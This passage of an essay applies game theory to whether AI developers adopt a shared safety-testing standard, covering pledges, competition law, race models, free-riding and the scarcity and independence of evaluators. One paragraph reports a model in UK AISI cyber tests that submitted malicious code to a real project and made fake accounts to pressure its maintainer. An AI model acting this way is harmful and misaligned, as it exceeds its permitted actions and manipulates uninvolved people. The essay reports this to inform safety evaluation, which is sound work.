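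Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus from 6 to 8, 10 or 14 for 38 of these groups. Ten rounds later, all four members were at maximum effort in 15 groups, while 11 groups still had at least one member at zero. The size of the increase made little difference. Eight of the 14 groups with a smaller increase got everyone to the maximum, compared with 7 of the 24 groups with the largest. Groups whose bonus stayed the same didn't improve, so a fresh start alone wasn't enough. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly by signaling to everyone that it was time to raise their effort.

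To see whether the gains would last, the experimenters returned the bonus to its original level in ten groups, eight of which were above zero at that point. Four of the eight stayed at their higher level or recovered it after a dip, and the other four fell. In the groups that recovered, some members kept their effort high after someone else had cut theirs.

That is a better record than that of Van Huyck's large groups, which collapsed as soon as effort became costly again. This may be partly because Brandts and Cooper's groups had only four members, who could see everyone's effort. In related experiments, groups that saw only the lowest effort were much less likely to recover when the bonus rose. Both differences are encouraging for a small industry, as long as its members can see what the others are doing.

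### Promises that nobody can check

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even in a stag hunt. If developer A abstains, it gets 3 when developer B adopts and only 2 when B abstains. A therefore wants B to adopt even if A plans to abstain, so it will promise to adopt either way, and B learns nothing from the promise. In the six-developer example, an abstainer gets zero whatever the others do, so it has no reason to lie. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested Aumann's argument in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) and found that agreements were more fragile when players had a reason to mislead each other.

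A bigger problem arises if developers can't tell whether a rival has really adopted the standard. Suppose a developer could run the tests carelessly, at almost no cost, and publish a report in the shared format without anyone noticing. If the other five test properly, it gets the full 1.5 in benefits and saves 0.8. Every developer has the same temptation, and reports from careless tests are soon worthless. Lack of verification would turn the stag hunt into something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

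This worry is plausible for AI testing, where the result can depend on how hard the testers tried. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dismissed a pledge by AI leaders to police themselves, saying such efforts by big tech companies had failed before, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). If she is right, more meetings won't help much unless someone outside the companies can check what they do afterwards.

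### Agreeing on a standard but not on which one

Each developer may want a common standard but prefer one built around its own tests, which its staff already know. If three of the six adopt one standard and three adopt another, each pays to adopt but has only two fellow adopters, so it loses 0.2. All six would be better off abstaining, even though they are all willing to test to a common standard. If they split four to two, the four each gain 0.1, and either of the other two would do better to switch to the majority's standard.

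Economists call the two-player version the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, found that messages made players significantly more likely to reach an equilibrium. One-way messages worked best, because when both players announce their favourite, they still disagree. In the stag hunt, by contrast, both players need to hear from each other. Developers probably face both problems, so they need assurances from everyone that they will adopt a standard, but only one proposal for which standard it should be.

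In "Coordination through Committees and Markets" (1988), Farrell and Saloner compared negotiating in a committee with letting firms adopt a standard and hope that others follow. The committee was slower, because each side held out for its own standard, but it was more likely to end in agreement. Combining the two worked better still. If this carries over to AI testing, developers should keep negotiating while each remains free to adopt a standard that others can join.

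### Competition law

Developers that want to make an agreement also have to consider competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. In December 2024, the FTC and the US Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so in 2025 companies had less official advice about what was allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in the summer of 2025.

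The question became much more contentious in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later described such requests as "moat-digging", or building defences against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

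The companies were already talking. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

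Most of this dispute is about developers slowing down together, not about their using the same tests. An agreement to delay new products reduces what customers can buy, whereas an agreement to run the same tests and publish the results gives customers more information and leaves each company free to release what it likes. A standard that forbade release until every rival had finished its review would be somewhere in between.

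US courts judge many collaborations under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A safety motive isn't enough to justify restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. But existing law leaves a fair amount of room for collaboration. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures, and limits damages if the companies have notified the government. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests.

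Most of the competition-law experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, even for an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that keep out competitors. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, but their answers didn't especially favour the companies asking for help.

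*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower proposal in Congress, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats. The bill would help with warnings about attacks, but it is less clear that it would help with a common set of tests. Officials haven't settled the wider question either. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. It also describes concerns from Europe's top competition enforcer about the need to regulate AI companies.

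Competition law therefore explains caution and delay better than it explains a lasting trap. A company's lawyers may well tell it to avoid a meeting when a lawsuit is pending, even if the meeting would be legal. But the companies could ask for a business review letter on a shared testing standard, and if they haven't, the legal risk is a weak excuse.

### Developers in other countries

Some of the companies whose participation matters may be in countries with different laws and little trust in each other's governments. If two of the six developers are abroad and won't join, adoption is worthwhile only if the other four all take part. If three are abroad and won't join, the remaining three are too few to make adoption worthwhile.

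This assumes that a foreign developer's results are worth as much as a domestic one's. They would be worth less if the companies sold to different customers, since fewer people would compare their models. A standard within one country might then provide most of the benefit. According to Mills, OpenAI called in September 2026 for US-led international technical standards. A standard led by one country is easier to start, but developers elsewhere may be less willing to accept it. This is the same battle of the sexes game as before, with governments now involved.

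### Pledges that take effect together

If the developers are in a trap of this kind, a conditional pledge is a low-risk way out. Each company promises to adopt a named standard on a named date, but only if at least three others make the same promise. If fewer than four sign, nobody has to do anything. If four or more sign, each signatory gains at least 0.1. With the example's payoffs, and assuming signatories keep their word, signing never leaves a company worse off than refusing.

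Treaties often work this way. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55 percent of emissions, had joined. A common starting date also removes the disadvantage of going first, because early adopters don't spend a long period following a standard that hardly anyone else uses.

If the pledge requires four signatures, the deal fails if any one signatory breaks its promise. If it requires five, the remaining four still gain if one drops out, but two refusals are enough to stop the pledge from taking effect. The required number should probably be higher when promises are hard to check, and the pledge should give an outsider enough access to check them.

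The pledge also has to name one standard. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate often succeed by choosing whatever stands out, even if it has no other advantage. An obvious standard can therefore be more useful than a slightly better one that the companies would argue about for years. If the obvious standard is worth only 0.25 per fellow adopter instead of 0.3, each company still gains 0.45 when all six adopt it, whereas each loses 0.2 if they split evenly between two better standards. A government institute or the standards body now planned could propose the standard, so that no developer has to accept a rival's proposal.

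A conditional pledge would also help show whether the developers are in a trap. A company that stays out only because it doubts that the others will join has no reason to refuse a promise that binds it only once enough of them do. If companies refused a pledge that was legal, verifiable and tied to a reasonable standard, the most likely explanation would be that they expected to do better by staying out while their rivals adopted the standard.

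## When one developer's adoption lowers another's gain

AI developers compete with each other, unlike the islanders in Diamond's model, where an extra carrier of nuts can only help the others. If one developer spends two months testing a model, a rival can release its own model first and later read the published findings without having paid for the tests. A developer that already has a safety certificate may also find it less valuable once everyone has one. Any of these effects could lead a developer to turn down even a well-designed conditional pledge.

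### Racing to release

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models act in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Among frontier developers, the two are hard to separate because tests before release take time, so a developer that chooses to adopt them also chooses to go more slowly.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner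 and 1 minus "enmity" to every other team. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By giving up a little safety, a team becomes more likely to win but makes any victory more dangerous. The two effects balance when

safety level = *μ* / (number of teams × enmity),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

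| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. One exception is when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it cuts the 60 percent in the table to 20 percent.

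This race has some strategic complementarity, but too little to produce a trap. Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what they would get if both were completely safe. If one team raised its level to 0.6, the other would do best to raise its own to about 0.56. That is less than one for one, so by Cooper and John's test the increases die out. Even a team that fully trusted its rival to be completely safe would do best with a safety level of about 0.82 rather than 1.

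A later model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, allows a second equilibrium. Teams go through many rounds of development, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A careless team works faster than a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close enough to outweigh all other income, the payoffs per round, as a share of the prize, are roughly as follows.

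| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team gets | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless team gets | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

When *p* is above 0.33, both teams do better if both are careful. But Han and colleagues simulated a population that imitates successful strategies, and found that it became careless whenever *p* was below about 0.78. They call the range between these values the dilemma zone.

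The payoffs imply that the dilemma zone contains two games. Below 0.67, a team does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.67, being careful is the best response to a careful rival, and there are two equilibria. Up to 0.78, however, a team still does better by being careless if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. With five teams, the prisoner's dilemma extends up to 0.87 and the dilemma zone up to 0.94.

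A setback probability of 0.67 is very high for a company that only skips some tests. So if developers are racing for one enormous prize in the near future, testing is probably a dilemma for them. In Han and colleagues' simulations, careful strategies do much better when the prize is far off and developers rely mainly on income from each successive model.

Shared danger can also create a second equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Drew Fudenberg also worked with Diamond on the search model.

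Suppose development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. Suppose also that safety research moves at half that speed, and that the risk of disaster doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. By Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, the firms can't keep to a safe pace permanently if that risk is below 10 percent a year. Between 10 and 25 percent, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. Above 25 percent, permanent racing isn't an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed, these thresholds would fall to 4 and 10 percent, because firms would give up less growth by waiting for it.

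Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, since a leader that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a discount rate of 30 percent and a disaster risk of 12 percent a year, restraint can last only if firms hide new models for no more than about eight months. Frontier developers release models often and respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to them. Armstrong and colleagues' result still gives some reason for a shared standard to require more detail about safeguards than about how far ahead each developer is.

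### Falling behind and getting ahead

The six-developer example can include these delays. Adopting still costs a developer 0.8 and gives it a benefit of 0.3 for each other developer that adopts. Suppose also that each developer that doesn't test releases early and takes business from every rival that does.

| Lost to each rival that skips tests | Taken from each rival that tests | Gain from adopting alone | Gain from adopting if all others do | Other adopters needed |
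|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.55 | +0.45 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.30 | +0.20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −1.05 | −0.05 | Never worthwhile |

When the two amounts are equal, delay leaves a developer 0.5 worse off whatever the others do. The developer loses 0.1 to a rival that skips the tests and gives up the chance to take 0.1 from one that runs them.

If falling behind hurts a developer more than getting ahead helps it, rivals' testing reduces its loss from delay. In the first row, that loss is 0.75 when nobody else tests and only 0.25 when everyone does, so adoption decisions are more complementary than before. Universal adoption remains an equilibrium, though a developer now needs four other adopters, rather than three, to make joining worthwhile. In the last row, being the only early developer is very valuable, so rivals' testing increases the loss from delay. Abstaining is then better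 whatever the others do, even though all six developers would still prefer universal adoption.

The last row is the most plausible if the first company to reach a capability can keep most of the market. The first row is more plausible if customers readily leave a developer that falls behind but rarely switch just to get a new model a few weeks earlier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that people dislike falling behind, but it isn't evidence of how much business real developers lose when they do.

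### How hard cooperation would be

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield left open whether AI developers would end up in a race to the bottom, but argued that companies could take steps to make cooperation more likely. They pointed out that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet don't usually compete by making their products less safe. They thought this was most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. They also noted that being first may not help much, because later companies can use the leader's research and know more about the market.

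Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains when everyone cooperates, small losses for anyone who cooperates alone, small gains for anyone who takes advantage of others, and large losses when nobody cooperates. Trust is about expectations, while the other four are payoffs, and changing those payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where trust is useful.

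Their examples from other industries suggest that companies need outside help to cooperate. They consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants for the industry, more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme for chemical companies. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute works with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. They also acknowledge that cooperation becomes harder if AI progress is sudden, because a company that gets years ahead has little reason to worry about how its rivals will respond later.

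*The Tragedy of Productivity*, first posted in December 2025, is more pessimistic. It argues that accelerating is a company's best choice whatever its rivals do, because it can gain a decisive lead if they hold back and must accelerate to survive if they don't. It also argues that even likely winners would prefer universal restraint, because a disaster would harm them too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and a lead may not last. If both arguments are right, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for everyone than universal restraint.

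Several concessions in the paper weaken its relevance to shared tests. It groups AI companies with governments, universities and businesses that use AI, and accepts that their payoffs may differ. A government afraid of losing a war, for instance, might accelerate regardless of what others do, while a company selling to hospitals might gain from testing once its rivals test. The paper also argues only informally that its conditions hold for AI, and leaves open whether the race is a social dilemma or an assurance problem (a game like the stag hunt).

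Other researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between countries to build superintelligence would be so dangerous that each would prefer to hold back if the other did. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and a coordination game for others in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

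These arguments are mostly about slowing AI development, which is a much greater sacrifice for a company than running an agreed set of tests. A developer could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over its overall speed but a stag hunt over whether to spend two weeks on testing. The case for treating a standard's adoption as a coordination problem is stronger when the standard requires a shorter delay.

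### Using other developers' findings

A developer can also save money by letting others do the testing. If one company finds and publishes a way around its model's safeguards, the others can check their own models for the same weakness at little cost.

Suppose that, in the six-developer example without delays, each adopter's findings are worth *s* to every developer that abstains. Adopters get nothing extra from these findings, because they would have found the same problems themselves. Each other adopter then reduces the value of a developer's own testing by *s*. If *k* others adopt, the gain from adopting instead of abstaining is

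(0.3 − *s*)*k* − 0.8.

When all five others adopt, this comes to 0.7 − 5*s*, so universal adoption is an equilibrium only if *s* is below 0.14.

| Value of each adopter's findings to an abstainer, *s* | Gain from adopting if all others do | Other adopters needed | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.70 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.05 | +0.45 | 4 | 64% |
| 0.12 | +0.10 | 5 | 89% |
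| 0.20 | −0.30 | Never worthwhile | None is enough |

When *s* is above 0.14, the developers face a dilemma rather than a coordination trap. All six would still get 0.7 each from universal adoption, but each would do better by dropping out. Adoption remains somewhat complementary until *s* reaches 0.3, since each new adopter reduces the others' loss from joining. Above 0.3, each new adopter makes the others less willing to join.

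Just below the threshold, adoption is possible but fragile. At *s* = 0.12, a developer will adopt only if it thinks each of the other five is at least 89 percent likely to adopt. If it expects even one of them to stay out, it will stay out too. So a little free-riding can leave a trap in place and make it much harder to escape.

The value of *s* probably varies a lot between kinds of testing. A new method for detecting deception is useful to every developer, as is the discovery of a weakness that many models share. A finding that one model gives bad medical advice in Portuguese is useful mainly to its own developer. Free-riding therefore discourages inventing tests more than running them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks, while fierce competition should lead them to invest considerably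 in preventing many other kinds of accident.

Some research is so widely useful that each developer might wait for another to do it. Suppose a study costs 0.8 and its results are worth 1 to each of the six developers. Each would do the study if it were sure nobody else would, so there are six equilibria in which one developer pays and the other five benefit without paying. The industry gains 5.2 in each equilibrium, but every developer would prefer to be one of the five. A developer would be less willing to do the study if it expected others to be more active.

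### Certificates and silence

A safety certificate could be worth most to a developer when few others have one. Suppose customers who insist on a certificate are worth 1.2 in total, split equally among the developers that hold one. If a certificate costs 0.8, the first developer to get one gains 0.4. A second would get only 0.6 in business, less than the cost, so it stays out. Adoption stops at one developer out of six because the others correctly expect the certificate to lose value as more developers get one.

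Sanford Grossman's "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality" and Paul Milgrom's "Good News and Bad News", both published in 1981, argue for the opposite result. If a seller can prove its product's quality but chooses not to, buyers should suspect that the quality is poor. Economists call the resulting chain of disclosures unravelling.

Suppose the six developers have safety scores from 1 to 6, each point is worth 1 in extra business, and publishing a score is free. If nobody publishes, customers assume an average score of 3.5, so the developer with a 6 does better by publishing. The average among the remaining developers is then 3, so the one with a 5 publishes too. This continues down the list until customers know every score, including the worst developer's, even if it doesn't publish.

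If publishing costs 0.8, the process stops earlier. The developer with a 3 publishes, because staying silent would leave it in a group that averages 2. The developer with a 2 stays silent, because silence gives it 1.5 and publishing would give it 1.2 after the cost. Four developers therefore adopt. If the benefits of comparison from the original six-developer example also applied, four adopters would be enough to make the other two adopt as well.

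Unravelling can start without coordination, because the safest developer gains by publishing even if nobody else does. So if its conditions held in AI, widespread adoption should already have begun with the companies that expect the best scores. One condition is that customers can trust and compare the results. Askell and colleagues doubted this, because most buyers can't judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software. Customers also can't tell which company is best overall if each publishes only the tests on which it does well.

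Customers must also know that a silent developer is withholding a score. Suppose publishing is free, but customers think each developer is only 50 percent likely to have run the test. They then value a silent developer at about 3, because many silent developers may have no result. Developers with scores of 1 or 2 don't publish, and one with a 3 gains nothing by publishing. A developer that fears a bad score may also skip the test, which is worse than hiding the result.

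Finally, unravelling requires customers to care about the danger. A hospital wants to know how often an AI system invents facts, because those errors would harm its own patients. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Unravelling is therefore likely to work better for ordinary product failures than for the severe risks that shared tests are mainly meant to catch.

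### Penalties, verification and shared costs

If developers abstain because they gain by it, making them more optimistic about each other won't help much. In the free-riding example with *s* = 0.2, a developer loses 0.8 by adopting alone and 0.3 by adopting when everyone else does. A penalty of more than 0.3 for abstaining makes universal adoption an equilibrium, but universal abstention remains one until the penalty reaches 0.8. A moderate penalty can therefore turn a dilemma into a coordination trap, and a joint pledge or common starting date then becomes useful. If inspectors catch only one abstainer in four, the fine has to be four times as large, more than 1.2 to make universal adoption an equilibrium and more than 3.2 to rule out universal abstention.

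Penalties can also do harm where the danger is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which covers later work on the race model by Han and others, reports that punishing all careless development discourages beneficial innovation in some cases. Punishing only developers who broke a voluntary commitment to be careful largely avoided this and still made development much safer. A company that plans to be careless might refuse to commit, so this works best if customers or governments also favour companies that commit.

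When a race is long, monitoring can largely take the place of a penalty. Suppose each round of Han and colleagues' game brings in 4 for the teams to share, care costs 1, carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and setbacks never happen. Without monitoring, a team always earns more by being careless. Now suppose inspectors catch a careless team in 60 percent of rounds, and it loses its income for those rounds. Against a careful rival, a team then earns an average of 1 per round if it is careful and 0.96 if it is careless. Against a careless rival, it earns 2.04 if it is careful and 1.28 if it is careless, so care earns more in both cases. In a short race for a large prize, losing a round's income makes little difference, so the penalty would have to put the release itself at risk.

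*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a similar concern from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology. She says outside evaluators can find problems but can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty to fix what the tests reveal and clear rules about who is responsible. Verification alone would help more with certificates, because if every developer had to run the same tests and let an outsider check the results, customers would no longer have to guess why a company was silent.

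Verification also lets developers punish each other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* considers an arrangement in which everyone cooperates until someone is caught cheating, and then nobody ever does again. Let *G* be the gain from cheating once, *v* the value of cooperation per period, *ψ* the chance of catching a cheat, and *δ* the weight that developers give to the next period. Cooperation can last if

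(1 − *δ*)*G* ≤ *δψv*.

With *s* = 0.2, *G* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.7. If developers decide every quarter and discount the future by 10 percent a year, a 1 percent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating. If each quarter also brings a 50 percent chance that someone permanently wins the race and cooperation ends, the required chance rises to about 45 percent. These figures assume that there are no false alarms and that five companies would abandon a useful standard because a sixth had cheated. Still, they suggest that a few long-lived rivals can manage the dilemma if they can check on each other.

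The most direct remedy for free-riding is to share the cost of research that everyone can use. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that AI companies work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government add to developers' contributions using a formula called quadratic finance, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project gets 6 if one developer gives 6, but 36 if six developers give 1 each, with the government paying the other 30.

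Matching greatly changes the incentive to contribute. Suppose each unit of research funding creates 1 unit of value, split evenly among the six developers. Without matching, a developer that gives 1 gets back only about 0.17. With matching, if the other five have each given 1, the sixth developer's contribution raises total funding from 25 to 36 and returns about 1.83 to that developer. A developer that gives alone still gets back only about 0.17, so the subsidy works only if developers expect others to contribute. It also doesn't stop a rival from skipping the tests and releasing its model first.

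## When evaluators are scarce and tests are weak

In Diamond's model, each islander who picks a coconut shortens the time other islanders with coconuts wait for a trading partner. A developer that adopts a shared evaluation standard could instead make other developers wait longer for evaluation, because it also needs skilled evaluators, secure computers to test on and time before release. The coconuts in the model are also all equally good, whereas a safety test can be so weak that passing it means very little.

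### Waiting for an evaluator

When evaluators are scarce, each new client causes a congestion externality, much as firms with vacancies make it harder for each other to hire. Suppose evaluators can finish 30 assessments a year and each developer needs four. If requests arrive at random and some assessments take much longer than others, the average time from request to result is about

1/(30 − 4*n*) years,

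where *n* is the number of developers. That is 26 days with four developers, 37 with five and 61 with six. The sixth developer adds more than three weeks to everyone's wait, which is a lot if a model is out of date after three months. With capacity for 40 assessments a year, all six would wait only 23 days.

The six-developer example, in which adopting costs 0.8 and brings 0.3 for each other adopter, can include a simpler version of this queue. Suppose that evaluators can serve *C* developers without delay, and that each adopter beyond *C* costs every adopter 0.5 by holding up releases. If *k* others adopt, the gain from adopting is

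0.3*k* − 0.8 − 0.5 × max(0, *k* + 1 − *C*).

| Number of others adopting | Gain if *C* = 3 | Gain if *C* = 4 | Gain if *C* = 5 | Gain if *C* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 |

If evaluators have capacity for only three developers, adopting is never worthwhile, however much the developers trust each other. With capacity for four, adoption stops at four. A fifth adopter would lose 0.1 and leave each of the first four 0.2 worse off, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of the extra comparison. Diamond's remedy, a subsidy, would do harm here unless it went to evaluators.

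Adoption could stay at four developers for a long time. No developer is waiting, so evaluators have little reason to hire, and no other developer joins because evaluators have no room. Each adopter gains 0.1, whereas all six developers would gain 0.7 if evaluators had room for them. The original example couldn't produce this kind of coordination trap, in which adoption is low but positive.

More demand should eventually bring in more evaluators, but training them takes time. Suppose all six developers adopt at once when evaluators can serve only three, and evaluators close half of the remaining shortfall each year. Each developer loses 0.8 in the first year and 0.05 in the second, then gains about 0.33 in the third and 0.51 in the fourth, roughly breaking even after four years. If developers can drop out after the first year, they probably will, and evaluators who expect this won't hire.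 A joint pledge would therefore have to last several years, or the developers would have to pay for training first. If the companies in the White House accord all hire auditors to meet the same deadlines, the queue could form before enough auditors are trained.

Some evaluators are also better than others. *How to Segment a Search Market* (Mekonnen, 2025) models buyers looking for sellers of unequal quality, each of whom can serve only one buyer. More buyers per seller means more trade in total but a smaller chance of a trade for each buyer, so the model has both a thick-market and a congestion externality. Buyers may crowd around the best sellers. The result is efficient only if buyers' bargaining power happens to match the effect of extra buyers on the number of meetings.

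Mekonnen finds that if crowding worsens quickly as more buyers arrive, sorting sellers into two groups is better than revealing each seller's exact quality. For AI, this would favour pass-or-fail accreditation of evaluators over a detailed ranking. But Mekonnen assumes that buyers want quality, and a developer hoping for a favourable report may not want the most thorough evaluator.

### How many evaluators there are

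*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that METR has about 35 employees, and that probably only a small fraction of them work directly on model evaluations. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Placing six people at each of six developers would take 36 people, more than METR's entire staff.

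Other evaluators can do some of this work, and one team can cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But if a standard required a dedicated team at every developer, there would soon be too few people to staff them.

Safe places to test are scarce too. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real, uninvolved people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the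 time, and has since tightened its security. Evaluators without similarly secure facilities can't safely take on more clients for this kind of test.

Thorough tests also use more computing power. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much of it an AI agent can use changes how capable the agent appears. An evaluator that saves money by keeping the limit low may therefore miss a dangerous ability.

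### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

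None of this shows that METR has been lenient, and its reviews of Anthropic have been fairly critical. The concern is more serious for a whole market of evaluators, since some will care less about their reputation or need the money more.

Credit ratings are an example. From about 1970, the main rating agencies began charging the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who bought them, so issuers could shop around for a good grade. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices were partly to blame. But "How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults as a third agency, Fitch, won business from the two largest. New AI evaluators could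 likewise shorten the wait for evaluations by being easier to satisfy.

Changing who assigns and pays auditors can make their reports much more truthful. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified AI evaluators, but a common fund seems quite practical.

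In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. Four days later, OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) describes them in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

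| Matter | The Forum's conditions | OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive customer data | Enough to challenge OpenAI's assumptions; partial inside access for testing safeguards |
| Number of assessors | Several organisations, free to publish their disagreements | Several assessors, taking different parts according to expertise |
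| Publication | Evaluators keep editorial control; companies get limited time to redact a few kinds of sensitive information | Companies get time to fix problems first and may request redactions |

The Forum also wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies, no payment that depends on their findings, and protection from lawsuits or loss of funding if the findings are unflattering. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and, as the Forum wants, doesn't tie payment to results. But an assessor can still soften its findings in the hope of being hired again.

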